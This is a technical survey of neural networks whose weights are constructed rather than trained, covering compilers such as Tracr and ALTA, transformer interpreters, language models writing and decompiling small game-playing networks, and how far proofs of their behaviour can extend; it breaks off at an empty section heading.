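# How far programmatically constructed neural networks can carry verifiable behavioral guarantees

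## Constructed networks and the kinds of guarantee they can carry

A neural network is a function that combines many simple arithmetic steps, and its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Almost every network in use got its weights from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A constructed network instead has weights chosen to carry out a known procedure. A person can set them by hand, a compiler can derive them from a program, or a language model can write them from a description, a practice called weight-space programming since November 2026.

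A checker can compare a constructed network with the known procedure it was built from, and for some small networks researchers have turned that comparison into a proof. It is much less clear how far such proofs extend, because the network has to run on real hardware and its owner may train it further or join it to learned parts. Any of these can make the proof no longer apply.

### Weights, layers and training

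A network is made of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

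*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives weights for a three-unit network that exactly computes XOR, the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first unit computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂). If both bits are 0, then h₁, h₂ and the output are all 0. If one bit is 1, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and the output is 0. Nobody trained this network, and this arithmetic covers every possible input, so it proves that the network is correct.

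For most tasks nobody knows what the weights should be, so training has to find them. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The University of Washington's *Neural Networks* lecture slides give the rule as w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the step size. After many repetitions the network does well on its training examples, but the procedure doesn't record why a particular weight has its value. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a controller trained this way as a black box for that reason.

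Constructed weights tend to look different from trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) rebuilt 21 transformers that another group had released as examples of weight-space programming for language tasks. In these networks, which Lehmann describes as "programs in network form", 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

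The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It keeps a vector for each position in its input, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes this sequence of updates as a residual stream. Feed-forward layers, often built with ReLU units, process each position separately, while attention layers carry information between positions. They use soft attention, which scores each position available to the current one by how well the two match, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Theoretical work often assumes hard attention, which uses only the best-matching positions. The difference matters for construction because a soft average always includes a little of the positions that the program is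 supposed to ignore.

### What a guarantee consists of

A behavioral guarantee has a specification, a domain, and a strength. The specification is an exact statement of the output, or property of the output, required for each input. The domain is the set of inputs for which the claim holds.

People who state a guarantee for a constructed network tend to leave out its domain, the inputs for which it holds. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied a constructed network of 177 weights that computes shortest distances in a graph whose edges have lengths from 1 to 5. Their lab notebook had recorded it as exact at all sizes, and it had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. The network is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong from 4,097 on, but the tests could not reveal this because no distance in graphs of that size can exceed 995. The notebook's claim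 was therefore false as written, though it becomes a theorem once it is restricted to distances up to 4,096.

The strongest guarantee is exact equality with a program, meaning that the network and the program give the same output on every input in the domain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this on all 10¹⁶ strings of sixteen digits for a network of 31,298 weights that applies the Luhn check, the checksum on payment card numbers. A certificate is a proof or exhaustive check of this sort for one network on its whole domain.

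A certificate can also prove that a network's output always has some property without fixing the output completely. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the usual form of such a property, in which every input that meets a precondition P must produce an output that meets a postcondition Q. Its example is ACAS Xu, a benchmark in which a network issues one of five advisories to an aircraft. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but it does not specify which of the other four advisories is best. An error bound is also a property of this kind. In *Spec2Weights*, the certificate for a 161-weight income tax network guarantees that the network's output is within $1.90 of the 2024 rate schedule for every income up to $2 million and two filing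 statuses. Safety requirements often take this form, which can be used even when nobody could write a program that computes the complete right answer.

When chance affects the outcome, it may be impossible for any controller to guarantee that a property always holds. The guarantee can then be a bound on a probability, for example that a vehicle leaves its lane with probability at most one in a million. This is still a deduction, but its premises include a mathematical model of the environment with all its probabilities. Gross checks written policies this way with a probabilistic model checker, in work that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite as concurrent with theirs.

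A statistical estimate from tests is a weaker guarantee. Someone runs the network on a sample of inputs, counts the errors and reports an error rate with a confidence interval. The estimate can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative by chance, and it applies only to inputs drawn the same way. Stronger support can follow for the same network. For example, a 194,618-weight network that detects check in chess made no errors on 100,132 legal positions, which supports only a statistical estimate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then used an automated theorem prover to show that the network is correct on every board with one white king, at most one piece per square and the two kings not adjacent.

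Setting a network's weights deliberately does not by itself provide any of the stronger kinds of guarantee. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had the language model Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a handwritten-digit classifier and did not allow fitting. After 50 rounds of feedback, three runs scored between 88.3% and 91.3% on the test images. Claude had built recognizable parts, such as line detectors and digit templates. But nobody can state exactly which pixel patterns are a 7, so there is no specification to prove the classifier meets, and its measured test accuracy is the only guarantee.

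### What a test leaves open

Suppose a network trained for the card-number domain passes a test on 20,000 random strings without an error. (In fact, gradient descent on the *Spec2Weights* architecture never got past chance.) The test covers only two in every trillion possible inputs. Passing it implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/20,000, or 0.015%, which still allows 1.5 trillion wrong answers across all 10¹⁶ strings. A network that fails on one string in a million, or ten billion strings in all, would pass the same test 98% of the time. Testing every string would show whether the network is always correct, but at a million strings a second it would take more than 300 years.

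Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often this happens with small faults. They changed single weights in four constructed networks, used certificates to find the 567 variants that were no longer exact, and tested each of these on 20,000 random inputs. The tests missed 42 of them. They missed none of the 186 faulty variants of an arithmetic circuit, where a fault shows up on many inputs, but missed 12 of 51 for the card-number network and 29 of 158 for a network that routes internet addresses, in which one unit may serve only a small part of the address space. Random testing is therefore much better at detecting faults that affect many inputs than faults that affect few.

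Trained networks pose a further difficulty because the test inputs usually come from the same source as the training examples. In the same study, networks trained to give the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099 reached 100% on held-out dates from those two centuries. On other centuries between 1600 and 2399, the final networks scored from 6.7% to 15.4%, where guessing gives 14.3%. Cordeiro and colleagues argue more generally that data alone cannot teach robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should change the output only slightly, because it concerns inputs that are in no data set.

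Exhaustive testing, where feasible, is a proof regardless of where the weights came from. The arithmetic circuit just mentioned has 327,680 possible inputs, and checking them all took 4.5 seconds. Construction helps most when there are too many inputs to test. The card-number network's weights are so regular that different strings often produce the same internal sums, leaving only 145 distinct cases at the end. As a result, its certificate took about a tenth of a second. Trained weights are arbitrary decimals, so their sums would not normally coincide like this. Methods exist for proving properties of trained networks, but they cannot rely on this shortcut.

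### The chain from intention to behavior

A proof about weights covers only part of what a user wants to know, because each step between the user's intention and the network's effects can fail independently. The steps are stating the intention as an exact specification, writing a program that meets it, constructing exact weights that carry out the program, running those weights on hardware with limited precision, and using the outputs in some environment.

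A proof cannot show that a specification matches what someone intended, since an intention is not a mathematical object. A network can be certified against an outdated tax schedule as easily as against the current one. The tax network in *Spec2Weights* has a subtler mismatch. *Spec2Weights* checked all the network's thresholds against the tax authority's announcement and found them correct. But the network computes the rate schedule, while the authority has a separate table for taxable incomes below $100,000, so someone who wanted "the 2024 tax" would get a proof of something slightly different.

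Mistakes between specification and program are ordinary bugs. The language model that wrote the day-of-week network set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so the network's answer for every date was off by a day. A certificate catches this sort of error immediately. The check found no correct answers, and changing the constant fixed the network.

The translation from program to weights may be only approximate. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. It converts steps that work on categories into lookup tables, but uses piecewise-linear approximations for steps that work on numbers. One remedy is to certify each finished network. The other is to prove once that every program in the language compiles to a network with the same behavior, a property called compiler correctness.

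Rounding can change a network's results when it runs on a computer. Float32, the standard 32-bit number format, holds every integer up to 2²⁴ exactly but rounds most other results, and 16-bit formats hold far fewer integers exactly. The shortest-path network starts from 4,096 and subtracts edge lengths. In float16, it is wrong after a single edge of length 5, because the result should be 4,091 and float16 holds only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. The order of additions can also change a rounded sum. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap and point out that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, does not specify the order.

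Finally, a guarantee depends on the network's environment. Inputs can fall outside the domain, and the network gives no warning when they do. For example, the day-of-week network returns a weekday even for a date that does not exist. Input values can also be meaningless, such as 0.97 where 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", and the network will still compute an output from them. When a network acts, its outputs also influence its later inputs, so the guarantee has to cover whole sequences of events. This is easy in tic-tac-toe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues followed their 9,481-weight player through all 1,264 games that can arise, including every choice between equally rated moves, and it lost none. But the network in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* steers a real tractor, and nobody can list everything that may happen in a field. A proof about that network would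 have to rely on assumptions about the tractor and the ground, and it would hold only where those assumptions do.

### From logical neurons to written weights

Setting weights by design is older than training. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 neuron model was a computing element that propositional logic could describe. In the 1990s researchers built finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, into recurrent networks, which pass a state from one step to the next. In 1995 Siegelmann and Sontag showed by exact construction that recurrent networks can carry out any computation. In their 1994 work on knowledge-based networks, Towell and Shavlik turned rules into starting weights and then trained the networks.

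RASP, introduced in 2021, is a programming language for transformers whose operations correspond roughly to attention and feed-forward layers. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a working compiler for it. They built Tracr to test tools for explaining trained networks, not to provide assurance. Because the mechanism of a compiled network is known, researchers can check whether a tool explains it correctly.

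On November 2, 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues) showed that a language model could write small game-playing networks without a training loop. Its evidence was how well the networks played, which is a statistical estimate. On November 26, *Spec2Weights* gave proofs certifying twelve written networks on stated domains, and the tax network within its error bound. These networks range from 127 to 194,618 weights, and none is a transformer.

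## How a program is compiled into transformer weights

A transformer computes only with attention and feed-forward layers, so a compiler has to turn every step of a program into one or the other. The RASP language makes this easier because each of its operations matches one of these layer types. The Tracr compiler then computes the weights.

### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value for each position of the input. The built-in variable `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. Programmers make new variables by applying ordinary functions at each position. On the input "hello", for example, `tokens == "l"` is true at positions 2 and 3 and false elsewhere. These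 elementwise functions correspond to feed-forward layers.

Information can move between positions only through two operations, select and aggregate. Select compares a query value at each position with a key value at every position and records which pairs meet a condition such as "equal" or "less than". Aggregate then gives each position the average of some variable over the positions it selected. Together they describe an attention head that divides its weight equally among the selected positions and gives none to the rest. To reverse a sequence of n tokens, position i selects position n − 1 − i and aggregates the tokens. Each position selects only one position, so the average is the token there. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position selects. With the condition "same token", it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello".

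RASP also has a transformer's restrictions. A program cannot repeat a step until some condition holds, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program also implies an architecture, because each aggregate needs a head in a layer after those that compute its inputs. Reversing a sequence takes two layers, since the program has to compute the length before it can match each position with its opposite.

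Weiss and colleagues checked these counts by training transformers of the predicted sizes and some smaller ones. On reversal, two-layer transformers averaged 99.9% accuracy and one-layer transformers 23.1%. On sorting, one-layer transformers reached 99.0%, although the predicted number of layers was two. They seem to have counted how often each token occurs, which is enough to sort when there are few possible tokens. So a RASP program gives an upper bound on the size a task needs, but a smaller network may solve the task with a different method.

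These networks all got their weights from training. Weiss and colleagues described the layout a program requires, but did not cover how to calculate the weights.

### From program to weights in Tracr

Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, calculates a transformer's weights from a RASP program, the list of tokens that can occur and the maximum input length. It first traces the program into a graph in which each operation is a node with arrows from the results it uses. Because the tokens and positions are limited, every variable has finitely many possible values. Tracr lists these values, though the list can include some that never occur in practice.

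Tracr then assigns each variable a place in the residual stream. A categorical variable gets one direction for every possible value, with a 1 in the direction of its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, which holds the number itself. Because variables never share directions and keep the same ones throughout the network, a layer can add its result to the stream without changing any other variable.

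Tracr turns each operation into a separate block. Elementwise functions become feed-forward blocks, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head with two matrices. W_QK computes the scores from queries and keys, and W_OV determines what the head copies and which directions it writes to. Tracr then uses the longest path through the graph to place each block in a layer after all its inputs, and merges blocks that can run in parallel. This ordering is correct but sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Finally, Tracr assembles the blocks into the weight matrices that standard transformer software uses.

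A RASP program may select nothing at some position, but a transformer's attention head has to attend to something because soft attention weights always sum to 1. Tracr therefore puts a start token before every input, and the head attends to it when the program selects nothing.

### A worked compilation

Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". With the variables renamed, the program is:

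```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x it should return 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr's version has a 14-dimensional residual stream. A version that accepts only the tokens x, a and c, and at most four of them, needs eleven dimensions: four for the tokens including the start token, four for the indices, one that always holds 1, and one each for `is_x` and `fraction`. After the embedding step, which turns tokens and positions into vectors, the stream looks like this:

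| Position | start | x | a | c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | one | is_x | fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The line that defines `is_x` becomes a feed-forward layer that needs only one ReLU unit. The unit's input weights are 1 for the direction "x" and 0 for the other ten, and its output weights are 1 for `is_x` and 0 for the other ten. It computes ReLU(1) = 1 at both x's and ReLU(0) = 0 elsewhere, so the `is_x` column changes to 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

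The other two lines become one attention head. The condition says that a position selects every index up to its own, so the part of W_QK that matches query indices (rows) with key indices (columns) is:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One more entry, 1/2, pairs the query's constant "one" with the key's "start" direction, and the rest of the 11 × 11 matrix is zero. The start token therefore scores 1/2 for every query, which is less than a selected position scores and more than an unselected one does. Tracr multiplies the matrix by 100 before the softmax, the function that converts scores into attention weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum.

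At the position of "a", the five scores are 50, 100, 100, 0 and 0. After the softmax, the x before it and the "a" itself each get a weight of almost exactly 1/2, the start token gets about 10⁻²², and the later positions get even less. Doing this for each position gives the attention weights below. W_OV has one nonzero entry, a 1 that copies `is_x` into `fraction`, so the output at each position is the dot product of its row with the `is_x` values 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

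| Query | start | x | a | c | x | fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The factor of 100 makes soft attention behave like hard attention here, with an error in exact arithmetic of about 5 × 10⁻²³, far too small for float32 to represent next to 0.5. Without the factor, the scores at "a" would be 0.5, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the x at the end would receive some weight in the average, and the result would be about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

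Tracr's finished network has four layers, but only the middle two, a feed-forward layer followed by an attention layer, do anything. The architecture alternates the two types and starts with attention, so the network also has an idle attention layer at the beginning and an idle feed-forward layer at the end.

The example also shows that a compiled transformer's domain is limited to the inputs it can represent. The eleven-dimensional version has directions for only three letters and four positions, so its domain is the 120 strings of one to four of those letters, few enough to check exhaustively.

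Longer programs chain such heads together. To sort a list of distinct numbers, one head attends equally to the start token and to every number smaller than the current one. It averages their values, which are 1 for the start token and 0 for the rest, so with w smaller numbers the result is 1/(1 + w). On the input 30, 10, 20 this gives 1/3, 1 and 1/2. A feed-forward layer converts these results to w, here 2, 0 and 1, which is each number's position in the sorted list, counting from 0. In the next attention layer, each position copies the number that belongs there. The program would fail on duplicates, because equal numbers would be assigned the same position and another would be left empty. Lindner and colleagues handle this by adding a small multiple of each number's index to the number before sorting.

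### Loops and rules in ALTA

Like RASP, Tracr has no loops, and its lookup tables can become very large. A table for a function of several variables needs an entry for every combination of their values. For example, a table that recognizes five-letter words would need 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) entries, even if the vocabulary had only a thousand words. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a language and compiler that address both problems.

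ALTA gets loops by using the same weights in every layer, a design known as the Universal Transformer. Running more layers repeats the same step more times, and a program can name a variable that signals when to stop. Instead of full tables, ALTA uses a list of transition rules, each stating conditions and a resulting change. A variable keeps its value if no rule applies. The compiler makes one hidden unit per rule, so the word recognizer would need a thousand units.

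The parity program, which determines whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, shows how attention heads and feed-forward rules work together. Each position has a `parity` variable that starts as its own bit, and a `done` variable that starts as 1 at the leftmost position and 0 elsewhere. In each layer, attention heads fetch both variables from the neighbor on the left. If that neighbor is done and the current position is not, the feed-forward rules combine the two parities and mark the current position as done. On the input 1, 0, 1, the second position's parity becomes 1 in the first layer, and the third's becomes 0 in the second layer. The final 0 means that the string has an even number of 1s.

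One rule sets `parity` to 1 if `done` is 0, the neighbor's `done` is 1, the neighbor's `parity` is 1 and the current `parity` is 0. A ReLU unit can test this by adding the four directions for those values and subtracting 3. The result is 1 if all four conditions hold and at most 0 otherwise. Because layers can only add to the residual stream, the unit's output has to subtract 1 from the direction for "parity is 0" as well as add 1 to the direction for "parity is 1".

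The program's correctness follows by a short induction, since each layer extends the finished part of the string by one position. The program needs N − 1 layers for N bits. This version fixes the maximum length at compile time because it gives every position its own number. Shaw and colleagues also wrote a version that uses only relative positions ("one to the left"), which handles any length with the same finite set of weights if it can run enough layers.

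A different program computes parity in a single layer by counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is odd. It needs a rule for every odd count, so longer inputs require a larger feed-forward layer rather than more layers. The program has 31 rules when reduced to those needed for strings of up to twenty bits, compared with 7 for the relative version.

Shaw and colleagues compiled two larger programs. One adds two whole numbers in N + 2 layers, where N is the number of digits in the longer one. The program works for numbers of any length, but the compiled network was tested only on a sample of pairs with between 1 and 50 digits. It made no errors, which gives a statistical estimate of its accuracy. The other program solves SCAN, a benchmark that requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. It builds a parse tree of the command, then walks through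 the tree to produce the actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the rules fit into fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The longest commands take up to 512 layers. The compiled network was right on every example in the data set, which is an exhaustive check if the data set is taken as the domain.

ALTA comes with an interpreter that runs a program directly, and the compiled network should agree with it apart from small numerical errors. The two can still differ if the program is badly written. If an attention head that should find one value finds none or several, the result is undefined. The interpreter stops with an error as soon as the program uses that result, but the compiled network has no such check and continues with whatever numbers are in the residual stream.

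### Compiling an interpreter instead of a program

Tracr and ALTA produce a new network for each program. An alternative is to compile an interpreter once and supply the program as part of the input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) sets the weights of a transformer so that each pass through its layers carries out one instruction. The input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory, and a loop feeds the output back in for the next instruction.

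The machine needs only one instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It takes three addresses, a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the machine continues at c; otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. Given unlimited memory, this instruction is enough for any computation, but the programs are long.

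*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended the idea from one type of instruction in ten layers to 22 types in eight. The standard version has 4.7 million weights, about 8,000 of which are nonzero. It has room for 928 instructions and 64 eight-bit numbers. A compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's instructions. Turkcan used it to run a sorting program, a Snake game, a simple 3D shooter and a 9 × 9 Sudoku solver.

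Loom represents each bit, including address bits, as −1 or +1. To fetch an instruction, an attention head compares the ten-bit address in the program counter with the address of every column in memory. The column with the matching address scores 10, and a column whose address differs in one bit scores 8. Loom multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, so a column that differs in one bit gets only about two billionths of the weight of the matching column.

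All 22 instructions share a single subtraction layer, and an earlier layer prepares the two numbers for it. For addition, the earlier layer negates one of the numbers, and for copying, it supplies zero as the number to subtract. The subtraction is exact because pairs of ReLU units can test thresholds exactly. For any integer t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) equals 1 if t is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

The bit of a − b worth P, where P is 1, 2, 4 and so on, depends only on D, the difference between a and b after dropping every bit above that one from both. It is 1 if D is from −P to −1 or from P to 2P − 1, and 0 otherwise. For 5 − 3, which is 101 − 011 in binary, the bit worth 2 has D = 1 − 3 = −2, so it is 1. The bits worth 1 and 4 have D = 0 and D = 2, so both are 0. The result is 010, or 2. Six ReLU units per bit carry out these tests. Turkcan proved that the formula is correct for numbers of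 any width and also checked all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

The evidence for Loom as a whole is weaker. Turkcan ran 111 tests: 42 of single instructions, 19 of instructions with several writes, and 50 of compiled C programs. Loom passed all of them and agreed with a conventional interpreter on every tested program.

Some instructions also have preconditions that the C compiler does not enforce. FIND looks up the position of a value in memory. If the value occurs twice, soft attention averages the two positions and returns an address that may not hold the value. A pointer outside the valid range makes LOAD or STORE use the wrong column. Loom keeps computing in such cases, where a conventional processor could stop with an error.

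It is also slow. Each step of the shooter takes about 500 instructions, and each instruction takes roughly 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, so a step takes about five seconds.

The company Percepta built a transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ programs can compile to. According to *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), it has seven layers, a 36-dimensional residual stream and 18 heads per layer. These dimensions imply about 63,500 weights in the layers, not counting the tables for input and output tokens. The network writes out a growing record of the computation, one token at a time, and looks up earlier entries as needed, whereas Loom overwrites its memory at each step.

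To look up entry i, a head gives each earlier entry j the key (2j, −j²) and uses the query (i, 1). The score is 2ij − j², which equals i² − (i − j)², so it is highest when j = i. The keys are points in a plane, and the best match is always on their outer boundary. A geometric search can therefore find it in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of entries, without scoring all of them. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) describes the system as running arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

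Tzamos claims a universal guarantee that if the compiled Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer will execute it correctly. A proof that the interpreter handles every WebAssembly instruction correctly would establish this, but the post gives an argument only for the lookup mechanism. The origin of the weights is somewhat unclear. The post mentions machinery for generating them but also says that the model "learns an interpreter", and Turkcan's comparison on the *Loom* project page lists them as "constructed or trained, unspecified". Percepta has also released code that it says compiles programs directly into transformer weights.

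*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction that also keeps its memory in a growing transcript. Each step appends the new contents of any address it changed, and a head reads an address by finding its most recent entry. Because the same weights run at every position, a head in the middle of an unfinished entry could read a partly written value. The construction relies only on reads at the markers between steps, where every earlier entry is complete.

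If the weights implement an interpreter, a single proof about them could cover every program the interpreter can run. But the program is then part of the input, so a guarantee about the Sudoku solver, for example, also depends on the solver's C code, the C compiler and whether the compiled program is loaded into memory correctly. Tracr and ALTA put the program in the weights, so the input cannot alter it.

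### Hand-built addition

For years, theorists have also set transformer weights without a compiler, to show what transformers can represent. Their techniques were scattered over many papers until *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collected them as recipes, from doing arithmetic in feed-forward layers to moving data with attention.

Addition allows an unusually direct comparison between hand-built and trained transformers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the looped-transformer paper, asked two coding assistants to train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened a public leaderboard with separate categories for trained and hand-coded weights. Contestants soon got a hand-coded network down to 36 parameters, when the smallest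 trained one had 311. *57 Parameters Is All You Need* (Zarechnev, 2026) later narrowed the gap with a trained network of 57 parameters.

Knowing the algorithm therefore reduces the parameter count on this task, but not by much. The more important difference is that whoever sets the weights by hand has a reason for each one and can turn those reasons into a proof. The leaderboard requires 99% accuracy but no such proof, and a hand-coded entry counts as showing that the architecture can represent addition.

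### Limits of compilation

Compiled transformers are wide relative to the programs they run because Tracr reserves directions for every variable in every layer, even if the program uses the variable only once. To test how much of this width is necessary, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The "fraction of x" network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

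Compressing a compiled network can change its algorithm. One compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but it appeared to store each number's target position as a single quantity instead of using one direction per position. The compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly, so a proof that relied on those labels would not apply to the compressed network.

Some RASP programs cannot be compiled into attention heads as written. RASP lets a programmer combine two conditions with "and" or "or", and a natural way to do this in a head is to add their scores. A position then scores 2 if it meets both conditions, 1 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so positions that score 2 take almost all the attention weight. This works for "and" but not for "or", which should treat scores of 1 and 2 alike. Lindner and colleagues proved that,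 except in special cases, no other choice of scores solves the problem if the conditions use separate variables. Programmers can instead define a new variable for each pair of values, but this multiplies the widths, so two variables with ten values each become one with a hundred.

Soft attention also has to approximate hard attention at every input length. If a selected position scores g more than each of the others after scaling, each ignored position still gets e⁻ᵍ times as much weight, so the total weight on n ignored positions can reach about n × e⁻ᵍ. Tracr's gap of at least 50 makes this negligible at any realistic length. Percepta avoids the problem by using hard attention, which ordinary language models do not have. With soft attention and no scaling, its lookup would give the neighboring entry 37% as much weight as the correct one, because their scores differ by only 1.

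Tracr and ALTA both omit layer normalization, a step in real language models that rescales the residual stream and would interfere with the exact values stored there. Neither language can express a probability distribution over next tokens, which is what a language model produces. Future compilers might overcome some of these restrictions.

A more basic limit is that a compiler needs a complete program. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, since nobody can write one in any other programming language either. Lindner and colleagues likewise think that Tracr will probably never compile full language models. Training can sometimes find a program that nobody has written. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), *Learning Transformer Programs* by Friedman and colleagues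 constrained transformers during training so that people could read the result as a program. But a program found this way only describes what the network does, whether or not that behavior is correct.

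## Networks whose weights a language model writes from a description

In weight-space programming, a language model starts from a loose description, such as the rules of a game, rather than the complete program a compiler needs, and works out both the procedure and the weights. Takehi and colleagues introduced the term on November 2, 2026, to cover writing, reading and repairing networks. In all three cases, the language model is not allowed to run a training loop, so it has to reason about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and set the weights accordingly.

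### A Breakout network in one reply

The main writing experiment used MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the board to keep a ball in play and break bricks with it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the game's rules and source code, along with a fixed architecture whose weights were all zero. The board is a 10 × 10 grid with six channels for different kinds of objects, so the network has 600 inputs. It has two layers of 32 units and one output for each of six actions, for a total of 20,486 weights, including biases. Astra had to supply all the weights in a single reply, without running any code or trying the network out.

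The network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. Takehi and colleagues trained a network of the same architecture for 500 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, and it averaged 25. Astra scored lower than the trained network on the other two games, with 53 points against 55 on Asterix and 53 against 89 on Seaquest.

Much of the Breakout margin probably comes from a weak baseline. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) cites another group's tuned PPO run that reached 679 on MinAtar Breakout, although its setup may have been different. So the experiment shows that Astra can write a network that plays well, but not that writing a network works better than training one.

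Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the network uses six of its 32 first-layer units. Two of these six detect the ball's direction. The other four compute where the ball will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the second layer steers the paddle there. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units switch fully on or off. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero and their median size is 0.08.

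### Replication and decompilation

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the original post. Astra's three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Its Asterix networks averaged 66, slightly above the original Asterix result, and its Seaquest networks averaged 26, about half the original Seaquest result.

To test whether Astra was reproducing a Breakout network from its training data, the team invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for standard Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. The networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both, so it was evidently working from the source code in the prompt.

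Goworek and colleagues then asked two language models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to translate Astra's Breakout network back into Python. The models worked separately. They could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and averaged the same 502.9 points over 1,000 games.

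This test provides strong evidence, but not a certificate. If the states were independent random draws from play, the rate of disagreement would be below about 0.006% with 95% confidence.

Even without a proof, a readable program is useful because it shows things that a score doesn't. Both models found that Astra's network has no connection to the bricks and only keeps the ball in play. But an accurate translation doesn't mean the behavior is good. The same two models also decompiled Breakout networks that scored 14 and 1, and their programs reproduced the networks' behavior, including its flaws, in every tested state.

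Here too, a program may match a network only on some inputs. Astra's network has weights so large that the decompiled programs agree with it even on boards that could never occur. The decision units in Opus 5.5's Breakout network have weights of magnitude about 3, and simple rules reproduce that network exactly only on boards that can occur in a real game.

### Written weights against written programs

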